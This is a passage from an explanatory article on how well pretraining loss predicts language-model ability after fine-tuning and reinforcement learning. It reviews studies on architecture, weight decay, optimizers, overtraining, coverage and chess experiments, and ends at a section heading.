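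The differences were clearest when these small networks had almost reached the lowest possible loss, and large language models are further from that floor. The normally trained network in the table was 0.008 above it, whereas the corrected estimate for Chinchilla is 0.16 nats. Liu and colleagues say that getting so close to the floor on real, large-scale text is not yet computationally practical. Their experiments show that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, but not how much this matters for models that still have a lot to learn from their corpus.

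### Deep networks and wide ones

Some of the earlier evidence from ordinary language models comes from Tay and colleagues, who, according to Liu and colleagues, found that a deep, narrow Transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports a similar case from ByteDance. Two Transformers, one wide and one deep, each had 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss, but the average scores on 14 benchmarks were almost identical, at 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one. The deep model did better on GSM8K (38.1 against 35.3) and MMLU (52.9 against 51.5), while the wide model did better on eight of the 14, including HellaSwag and PIQA. The models also had different peak learning rates, so shape may not be the only cause of these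 differences.

KEEL is a design for very deep networks. Transformers repeatedly rescale the numbers that pass between layers, a step called layer normalization. Most current models normalize the input to each layer's computation. An older design adds the computation's output to the signal carried over from the layer below and normalizes the sum, but the training signal then fades as it travels back through many layers. KEEL keeps the older order and prevents the fading by giving the carried-over signal more weight.

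At the lowest of three learning rates, an ordinary network reached a slightly lower training loss than KEEL, but KEEL had a higher average score, 50.5 to 49.5. KEEL's lead came entirely from five tests (MMLU, CommonsenseQA, a collection of admission and qualification exams, and two Chinese exam benchmarks). On the other nine, it scored about 0.4 points lower on average. All five are multiple-choice tests that evaluators often run by asking for an option letter, so part of the gain could come from learning that format. The comparison used one run of each design, so some of the gain could also be luck.

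KEEL's larger gains are consistent with the loss. When Chen and Wei trained both designs on FineWeb-Edu with a suitable learning rate for each, KEEL had the lower loss and the higher average score. The mismatch at the lowest learning rate is a good reason to check benchmark scores as well as loss when comparing architectures. However, a gap of one point is small compared with the differences that scale usually brings.

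### Weight decay

A developer also chooses training settings, usually by looking for the lowest validation loss. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update:

new weight = updated weight − learning rate × λ × old weight

With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual λ of 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.01 percent per step. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

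In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. By plasticity they mean how well a model learns from further training. The table gives the best value of λ they tried for each purpose. The last column uses average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

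| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one to fine-tune. The exception was the largest model, where the same value was best by both criteria. The researchers tried only a few values in each case, so the true best values could be closer together or further apart than those in the table.

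Han and colleagues also found that weight decay makes a network's representations of different categories of text easier to separate with a linear classifier, restrains the attention layers, and reduces overfitting to the training text. They suggest that these changes may explain the better fine-tuning. The first change fits the experiments with artificial text, where models of equal loss differed in how much information a linear classifier could get from their features.

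In this study, developers who chose λ by validation loss alone would have raised it from the default of 0.1 to at least 0.5 at 20 tokens per parameter, which was roughly the right direction. At 140 tokens per parameter, they would have kept the default and missed the better setting.

### Muon and AdamW

The optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights, can matter in the same way. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, updates a matrix of weights as a whole, equally strongly in all directions. It usually reaches a lower pretraining loss with the same compute, and developers have used it or its variants for some frontier models.

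In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) asked whether Muon's advantage survives fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on four datasets covering school mathematics, mathematical questions and answers, instructions, and music. The study took nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

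Fine-tuning a model more aggressively generally teaches it more of the new text but makes it forget more of its pretraining text. The researchers therefore measured loss on both texts after fine-tuning. They varied the learning rate to find the best combinations of the two losses that each base model could reach.

When models with 60 million parameters were fine-tuned on StackMathQA, a dataset of mathematical questions and answers, those pretrained on 2.4 billion tokens had better results with the Muon optimizer than with AdamW. With more pretraining, AdamW did better, although Muon's pretraining loss was lower at every amount of data. The reversal also appeared when the researchers chose each optimizer's settings for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss.

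The crossover came at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for those with 600 million. In total tokens the change is smaller, from 9.6 billion to 6 billion. The crossover for the larger models is below the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so a developer training at that ratio would be better off with AdamW for this kind of fine-tuning. The crossover point depends on the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues do not expect a crossover when the fine-tuning text is close to the pretraining text, since fine-tuning then amounts to more pretraining.

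They trace the reversal to something the loss on a token does not capture. Before computing probabilities, a language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. Suppose that there are only three tokens:

| Model | Correct score | Wrong scores | Probability of the correct token | Margin-to-spread ratio |
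|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.18 and −0.22 | 0.91 | 15.1 |
| Second | 3 | 0.64 and −2.30 | 0.91 | 2.6 |

Both models give the correct token the same probability, so they have the same loss on it. But the second model puts much more of the remaining probability on a single wrong token, so a smaller disturbance than in the first model could push that token ahead of the correct one.

In the real models, Muon had the larger ratio after a little pretraining, but AdamW did after a lot. Li and colleagues also proved a related result for a single matrix that stores facts. After one update, the ratio for ordinary gradient descent rises relative to Muon's as the number of facts grows, until it is about 1.18 times Muon's. The proof doesn't cover AdamW. In the language models, the crossover in the ratio may come at a different point from the crossover after fine-tuning.

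The study is much larger than most on this question, but it measures losses, and a better combination of two losses may not mean more correct answers on a mathematics test. The models are also small, so the finding would matter for today's largest systems only if the trend towards an earlier crossover in larger models continued well beyond 600 million parameters.

### Pretraining for too long

In Li's experiments, more pretraining changed which optimizer was better. Some of the same researchers had earlier found cases where more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to different checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model improved on every benchmark they tried as pretraining continued. After tuning on a dataset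 of conversations from Anthropic, however, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test. It was also about 2 percent worse on standard benchmarks such as ARC and PIQA. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as much text.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, a strong term for a 2 or 3 percent drop in performance. The drop also depended on the task. When they trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, results on those questions kept improving with more pretraining. However, the checkpoints with more pretraining lost more of their earlier abilities during this tuning, and they ended up with lower scores on PIQA than those with less pretraining.

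The OLMo-1B comparison used checkpoints from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoint differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To remove that difference, the researchers trained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more a given amount of noise raised its perplexity. With enough noise, perplexity first fell and then rose as pretraining grew longer.

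Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. Even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each new task, models with 30 million parameters eventually got worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two of the six, they also got worse at the new task itself. A lower learning rate could limit the forgetting, but the model then learned less.

Their explanation uses a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If someone later adds noise of variance γ² to every weight in a network with d dimensions, that feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. If 2dγ² is 0.2, a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and raises it by 0.1 after the noise, so learning it still reduces the loss overall. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises it by 0.02, so learning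 it increases the loss overall. Long pretraining adds more and more of these weak features.

This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that models became flatter with longer training, because Liu's models had nothing left to learn and were moving among equally good solutions. Springer's models were still lowering their loss by learning new features, and later changes could damage each of those features. Large models trained on natural text are probably more like Springer's.

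The problem did not appear in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion training tokens, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it is widespread. At that point, OLMo-7B had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the decline depends on this ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters might not show it until about 17.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would appear there. This matters in practice because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

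Developers may also be able to prevent some of the damage during pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues tested training methods that favour flat solutions, including one that explicitly looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report that these methods reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, and that the settings with the lowest pretraining loss were not always the best.

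A model's sensitivity to changes in its weights can be useful. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that makes many random changes to a pretrained model's weights, keeps the versions that do best on a task, and combines their answers by voting. Useful versions are very rare near a small model's weights, but so common near those of a large, well-pretrained model that this crude search is competitive with standard post-training methods. A random change can therefore make a model worse at predicting web text but better at a particular task, and pretraining loss does not measure that improvement.

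### Choosing a base model to fine-tune

Benchmark scores for base models may also fail to show which model will be better after fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026) followed checkpoints through fine-tuning and found that most models' scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data. The slopes differed, so a model that started behind could overtake another. For example, if one model starts at 44 points and gains 1 point with each doubling of the data, and another starts at 40 and gains 3, they are level after two doublings. Someone who compared only the base models, or tested them after a little fine-tuning, would choose the first model, even though the second would score higher with more data.

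Models with similar scores after fine-tuning can also respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly trained model into six branches that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1 percent of what had come before. After the same fine-tuning, the branches scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests, and general capability. Identical further training then led to very different results because of the difference in pretraining data.

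Loss on the right text may still rank base models correctly. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) measured how well three base models predicted the decisive actions in records of software agents at work. The researchers then gave all three the same fine-tuning and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems:

| Base model | Loss on decisive actions, bits per byte | Score after fine-tuning |
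|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 28.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.092 | 61.2 |

The order is right, but a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six. Ranking these models is also easier than ranking two versions of the same model with slightly different weight decay, because these models differ far more in ability.

### Why loss can still fix scores when the data are fixed

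Du and colleagues found that models of three sizes, trained on the same corpus, fell on a single curve of score against loss. They tested base models without further training, so every score came from the models' existing predictions. The OLMo-1B results are consistent with this. Before instruction tuning, the checkpoint trained for longer scored higher on every benchmark, as a lower loss would suggest. It fell behind only after tuning changed its weights.

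The single curve also depended on Du and colleagues using the same architecture, training recipe and corpus for all their models. Their results therefore don't show the effect of changing the optimizer or weight decay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the architecture and found that changing it affected the relation between losses much less than changing the corpus did. KEEL's one-point lead would be a small departure from such a curve.

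Liu's and Du's results on model size are harder to reconcile. In Liu's experiments, larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss, whereas Du's models fell on the same curve regardless of size. Part of the explanation may be that Liu's team trained a classifier on each model's features, while Du's prompted the models directly. But Liu and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, despite similar perplexity. How close the models are to the lowest possible loss may matter more. Near that minimum, a model can keep improving in ways that barely affect its loss. Further away, as Du's models presumably were, most improvements still lower the loss, and a difference of a point or two between models with equal loss would be hard to see on a curve that covers a much wider range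 of scores.

Loss is most reliable for comparing base models that were trained on the same data with the same recipe and whose losses clearly differ. If two models have nearly equal losses but were trained with different optimizers or settings, it is better to choose between them by fine-tuning both on samples of the intended task, using at least two sample sizes.

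## What loss says about results after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas fine-tuning uses answers that someone else wrote. In a common version for mathematics and programming, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of receiving any reward in eight attempts, and at a success rate of 0.1 percent the chance is below 1 percent.

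Repeated sampling has a similar limit. A developer who can check answers automatically can draw N of them and keep one that passes, but only if at least one is correct. The share of problems where this happens is called pass@N. Both methods depend on how often the base model produces good answers, which its loss only partly indicates.

### The mean and the tail

Chen and colleagues measure what a model is likely to miss with a quantity they call the coverage profile. Suppose someone draws an answer from the data distribution, the true distribution behind the training text, and divides the probability it had there by the probability the model gives it. The coverage profile at N is the share of answers for which this ratio is at least N:

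Cov(N) = P[ p_data(answer | prompt) / p_model(answer | prompt) ≥ N ]

Despite its name, the profile counts failures, so smaller is better. If the data distribution always gives a certain answer and the model gives it once in a thousand tries, that answer counts as missed at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000.

The loss depends on the same ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is the model's shortfall on an answer, in nats, and the mean shortfall is the KL divergence, summed over the answer's tokens. Two models can therefore have the same mean shortfall but differ in how many answers have a very large one.

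Suppose model A falls 2 nats short on every answer, while model B is exact on 80 percent of answers and falls 10 nats short on the other 20 percent. Both have an average shortfall of 2 nats. A shortfall of 2 nats is a probability ratio of about 7.4, and a shortfall of 10 nats is a ratio of about 22,000. The last two rows of the table assume that each question has a single right answer, which the data distribution always gives.

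| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shortfall | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| Share missed at N = 5 | 100% | 20% |
| Share missed at N = 100 | 0% | 20% |
| pass@5 | 52% | 80% |
| pass@100 | almost 100% | 80% |

Model B is better with five samples, and model A is better with a hundred. The coverage profile ranks them correctly in both cases, but it exaggerates A's weakness at N = 5 because it counts each answer as either missed or not missed. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile matches the success of repeated sampling up to constant and logarithmic factors. A model that misses few answers at N can do nearly as well as the data distribution with somewhat more than N samples. If it misses many, N samples will fall short by a comparable amount on at least one task.

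### How much a low loss guarantees

A small mean limits how large the tail can be. For N above e (about 2.7), Chen and colleagues give the bound

Cov(N) ≤ KL / log(N/e)

For models A and B, with a KL divergence of 2 nats, the bound at 100 samples is 2/3.6, or 55 percent. The bound holds for both models but is far above the actual values of 0 and 20 percent. At five samples it exceeds 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. No formula that uses only the KL divergence could give a much tighter bound in general, because some pairs of distributions come close to this one.

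The bound gets much weaker as answers get longer. Guaranteeing that a model with a divergence of 2 nats misses at most 10 percent of answers takes about 1.3 billion samples. If the answers were twice as long and the model were equally good at each token, the divergence would be 4 nats and the number of samples about 6 × 10^17. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can be thousands of tokens long, so a modest loss per token gives almost no guarantee that the model will ever find the answer.

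### Why training can still produce good coverage

Chen and colleagues' main theorem explains why models do better than this bound suggests. It applies to the model that gives the training data the highest likelihood, and it has roughly the form

Cov(N) ≲ fine term / log N + coarse term

Both terms shrink as the number of training examples grows, and both are larger for more flexible families of models. Neither depends explicitly on the answer's length, whereas the corresponding guarantee for the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it. The fine term also contributes less as N increases. In this sense, next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss.

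The proof relies on the logarithmic penalty for giving training answers too little probability. If a model gives an answer N times less probability than the data distribution does, its log-likelihood on that example is log N nats lower. The theorem assumes that the data distribution is among the models that training could choose. A model that gave many answers too little probability would have a much lower likelihood than the data distribution, so it could not be the maximum-likelihood model.

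A model can have good coverage even when its KL divergence is infinite. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is "yes", the rest are "no", and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61 percent chance that none of them is a "yes". In that case, the maximum-likelihood model gives "yes" a probability of zero, which makes its KL divergence infinite. But it fails to cover only one answer in a thousand, whatever the value of N.

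Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small Transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. By the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, while the coverage profile was the same at all three lengths. The task's design helps explain this. In 5 percent of the graphs, half the layers had a fork, and the rule for choosing a branch was too hard to learn. A model that guessed at every fork would fall 2.8 nats short on such a graph with 8 layers and 8.3 nats short with 24. The mean therefore grows with length, but the hard graphs still make up 5 percent of the total.

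### Lower loss and fewer solved problems

The experiment in which coverage worsened while the KL divergence kept falling used another version of this task. Every graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. The data followed one rule for choosing the path in 90 percent of graphs and the opposite rule in the rest. Telling the two kinds of graph apart required a calculation using half of the points, which the model could not learn during its training.

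A model in this position has to divide its probability between the two rules. The table shows my-rule-or-yours arithmetic for two ways of dividing it, if the model cannot tell the graphs apart at all:

| Probability given to the common and the rare rule | KL divergence, in nats | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Moving from the first row to the second halves the divergence and makes a single answer much more reliable, but it lowers the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. In the experiment, coverage was best partway through training, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. After that, the model kept lowering its divergence by favouring the common kind. Coverage and KL divergence predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was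 large.

This happened while Chen and colleagues were fine-tuning the model on the 90 to 10 mixture, after first training it on an equal mixture of three kinds of graph. The result shows that the loss can mislead when one kind of problem is much rarer than another and the model cannot distinguish them, but it doesn't establish how often this happens when a large model is pretrained.

Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing a checkpoint without knowing the true probabilities. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other and counts the held-out answers to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count in any comparison, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. Suppose N is 10 and two checkpoints, X and Y, are compared on 100 answers. Y gives 12 of the answers at least ten times as much probability as X does,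 and X gives 3 others at least ten times as much as Y does. X therefore scores 12 and Y scores 3, so Y wins. X could still have the lower mean loss if its loss were 0.4 nats lower on each of the other 85 answers.

The tournament requires only the probabilities that each checkpoint gives to held-out answers, which a developer has to compute for the loss anyway. Chen and colleagues prove that the winner's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, though the winner may need more samples to reach it. In the graph experiment, the tournament selected checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. Chen and colleagues have not tried the tournament on a large language model.

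### What the theory assumes

Chen and colleagues' results are weaker when no available model matches the data distribution, though the tournament does not need such a match. Their main theorem describes the model with the highest possible likelihood, which real training only approaches. For a simple linear model, they prove that coverage under ordinary gradient descent can worsen as answers get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes this problem.

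The training text must also contain good answers to the task. If the data distribution gives the right answer one time in ten, a model that misses 1 percent of the data's answers at N = 10 could miss up to 10 percent of the right answers at N = 100. The theory also assumes that the task's prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

A user may not need a model to cover whole answers, because the model might give very little probability to the worked solutions in the data and still reach the right final answers through different steps. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated sampling needs coverage, but they do not know the minimum that reinforcement learning needs.

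### Loss and reinforcement learning in chess

The most detailed evidence for loss as a proxy comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the game because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games, then fine-tuned them on puzzles, using examples that list several possible continuations before the chosen one. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution.

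Their formula for the score after reinforcement learning comes from 36 runs, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

The score is pass@1 on medium-difficulty puzzles, L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in FLOPs. The function f gives the score at 10^20 FLOPs, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute.

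Lower loss went with a higher score throughout. The rank correlation between them had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10^20. On the researchers' fitted curve, a fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.48 corresponds to a rise in the expected score at 10^20 FLOPs from about 24 to 30 percent. Loss accounted for 98 percent of the variance in scores at that point, up from 70 percent before reinforcement learning. This may be because some models had learned the reasoning format better than others during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning evened out those differences.

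The gain from further reinforcement learning depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. Ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, depending on which model size the researchers left out when refitting the formula. Larger models gained slightly faster. More pretraining also raised the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning.

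The formula predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 1.0 point when the researchers supplied the measured loss, and 1.9 points when they had to forecast the loss too. When they left out all the runs with 680 million parameters, the error for those runs rose to 4.8 points. The formula also assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, which holds only until a model nears its ceiling.

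Loss also tracked performance under repeated sampling. After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, it explained 77 percent of the variance in pass@1 and 89 percent in pass@16. This is consistent with the coverage theory, under which loss can miss differences in the tail but does not have to. Shen and colleagues compared models with widely varying losses that differed in size and length of pretraining but shared a design, a training recipe and a data source. They did not vary the optimizer or weight decay, which can change how well a model responds to fine-tuning even at similar loss.

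### The check on mathematics text

Chess needs only 81 tokens in this encoding and no knowledge of the world, and each puzzle has a single accepted solution. To test whether the pattern extends to language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with the OLMo 2 design and about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning with about 25,000 problems.

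Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and this relation tightened with more reinforcement learning. The gain from extra compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers found similar trends on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

This check is weaker than the chess experiment because all the checkpoints come from one pretraining run. Loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and anything else that changed steadily during pretraining would have predicted the scores too. Shen and colleagues call it a qualitative case study. It does show that loss is useful for ranking widely spaced checkpoints from a single run, which is easier than choosing among neighbouring ones.

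### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

How much the base model's coverage matters depends on whether reinforcement learning can go beyond it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods do not. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, sampling up to hundreds or thousands of answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

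A hypothetical example shows how the pass@k curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and can't solve the other 10. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 70 problems and can't solve the other 30. Its pass@1 rises from 4.5 to 56 percent, while its pass@256 falls from 90 to 70 percent.

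With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where code has to pass tests, and the curves crossed there too. They also found that the base models gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

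If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's pass@N at large N is an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, and developers should judge pretraining by coverage. Several groups have disputed this. Shen and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones, and that Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite view in its title, for training that presents problems in a planned order.

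Shen and colleagues used chess to study how reinforcement learning changes the probabilities a model gives to individual moves. If training only sharpened the model's preferences, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to some power and rescaled. Squaring probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling, in the same order. In a model with 50 million parameters, the best-fitting power explained only about 17 percent of the change. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These mixed effects may explain why reinforcement learning raised pass@1 at every model size but left pass@16 nearly flat in the larger models.

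These results can be reconciled with Yue's. A move with a probability of 1 percent has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples, so by the pass@N standard the model could already find it. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about a million attempts. A model that learned each move from a different puzzle could then solve a problem that was previously out of reach, using only moves it could already produce. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether one counts individual moves or whole solutions.

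### Predicting which problems will improve

Even a loss that predicts a model's average score may not predict which problems the model will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs, eight from one 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and ten from another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, while Qwen2.5-Math was a base model specialized in mathematics. Duan sampled 256 answers to most problems before post-training and 64 afterwards, and focused on problems the starting model solved at least once but less than 10 percent of the time.

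Largely the same subset of these problems improved in runs by different groups using different methods. From this consistency, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. The correlation between the two starting models' gains was only 0.25, so training may improve one model on a problem but not the other.

Duan then tested signals that are available before training. Some of them measure how well the starting model predicts a correct solution written by a larger model:

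| Signal | Correlation with average gain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Correlation with average gain, Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Mean log probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |

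The mean log probability per token is close to task loss with the sign reversed, and it was one of the weaker signals for both models. The probability of the whole solution was a stronger signal, as one would expect if what matters is whether the model can produce a complete answer. The best signal or combination of signals captured only 30 percent of the predictable variation for one model and 24 percent for the other.

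Gains were easier to predict from an already post-trained checkpoint than from the starting model. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single checkpoint from another family of runs. The average correlation was 0.52 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model. The checkpoint was the better predictor for 17 of the 18 runs.

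Part of that advantage came from shared measurement error. Each gain is the score after training minus an estimate of the score before it, so if the estimate is too low, every run seems to improve on that problem. When Duan used separate samples of the starting model for the two sides of the comparison, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. They were still higher than those of the best signals from the starting model, which reached 0.28 and 0.16, though the lead was smaller for DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

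The study cannot settle the dispute over new abilities, because it left out problems that the starting model never solved. It also doesn't directly help a developer with a new base model, which has no post-trained checkpoint yet. But it helps explain why the chess results looked so favourable. The signals captured 54 and 58 percent of the predictable variation in accuracy after training, about twice as much as for gains in accuracy, because a model's final accuracy partly reflects what it could do at the start. In chess, too, Shen and colleagues could use the loss to predict the level of the score more accurately than how fast it would rise.

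## Whether likelihood or capability is the objective of pretraining

Chen and colleagues' tournament can lead a developer to reject the checkpoint with the lowest loss and keep one that produces better samples. The developer is then treating low loss as a means to something else, even though the program that trained both checkpoints only adjusted weights to reduce the loss. People will probably say the objective of pretraining is likelihood if they look at the program, and capability if they look at the developer.

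People who disagree about whether likelihood or capability is the objective of pretraining are partly answering different questions. In machine learning, an objective is usually the quantity that a training program computes and reduces, which in pretraining is the next-token loss on batches of text from the corpus. But the word can also mean the measure developers use to choose between models, settings and corpora, or the use they want to make of the finished model. What the trained model itself pursues, if anything, is a separate question. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which is a standard for judging results, from a target state, which is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, and a success metric need not become a target state.

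Whether a model that predicts its corpus better but answers questions worse counts as a failure depends on the objective of pretraining. It has failed if the objective is capability, but if the objective is likelihood, it has succeeded and the worse answers are an unwelcome side effect.

### What a weight update depends on

The case for likelihood as the objective rests on what happens during a training run. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text and works out how a small change to each weight would affect that loss. The calculation starts from the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next.

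After "the cat sat", the example model gave "down" a probability of 0.25, "on" 0.5 and "still" 0.25. If the next word in the text is "down", the derivatives of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The program passes these derivatives back through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the score for "down" and lower the other two. No benchmark score enters the calculation. Two teams that ran the same code on the same data with the same random seed would get the same model, even if one wanted it to translate and the other wanted it to write novels.

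Updates depend on weight decay and the optimizer as well as on likelihood, and those choices can leave a model with lower pretraining loss but worse results after fine-tuning.

A more serious difficulty is that likelihood is always measured on some text. A tiny model could reach almost zero loss after very little training on a corpus of one letter repeated a trillion times. Nobody trains on such a corpus, because the model would be useless. Someone who thinks likelihood is the objective can specify the likelihood of a particular corpus, but then something other than likelihood must have determined the choice of corpus.

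### What developers change when loss and ability conflict

The case for capability begins with that choice. A weighted version of the loss shows how much developers decide before training starts:

loss = −Σ w × log p(token | the text before it) / Σ w

Here w is the weight of each token in the average. In plain next-token training, every token in the corpus has a weight of 1. Dropping a document gives its tokens a weight of 0, and including it twice gives them a weight of 2. The formula measures how well a model predicts the weighted text, but it does not determine the weights.

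Pretraining researchers often explain such choices by pointing to capability. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) train on the tokens that "best benefit downstream applications". Lourie and colleagues ask whether conclusions about pretraining loss have consequences for "the capabilities we ultimately care about". Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, and also compared the two models' test scores.

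When loss and test scores disagree, developers usually still aim for higher scores and change the loss. They can alter the corpus, the weight of each token or the loss formula. Some researchers replace accuracy with task loss because it is often easier to forecast, but they still want correct answers.

Capability, however, is hard to define as an objective. Developers cannot measure ability in general, only scores on particular tests, and the ranking of two corpora can depend on the test. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, the better corpus for MMLU was the worse one for HellaSwag and PIQA. A developer can call one corpus better only after specifying which capability matters. A benchmark score is also only a proxy, and a developer can raise it without improving the model by letting test questions into the corpus.

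### One process inside another

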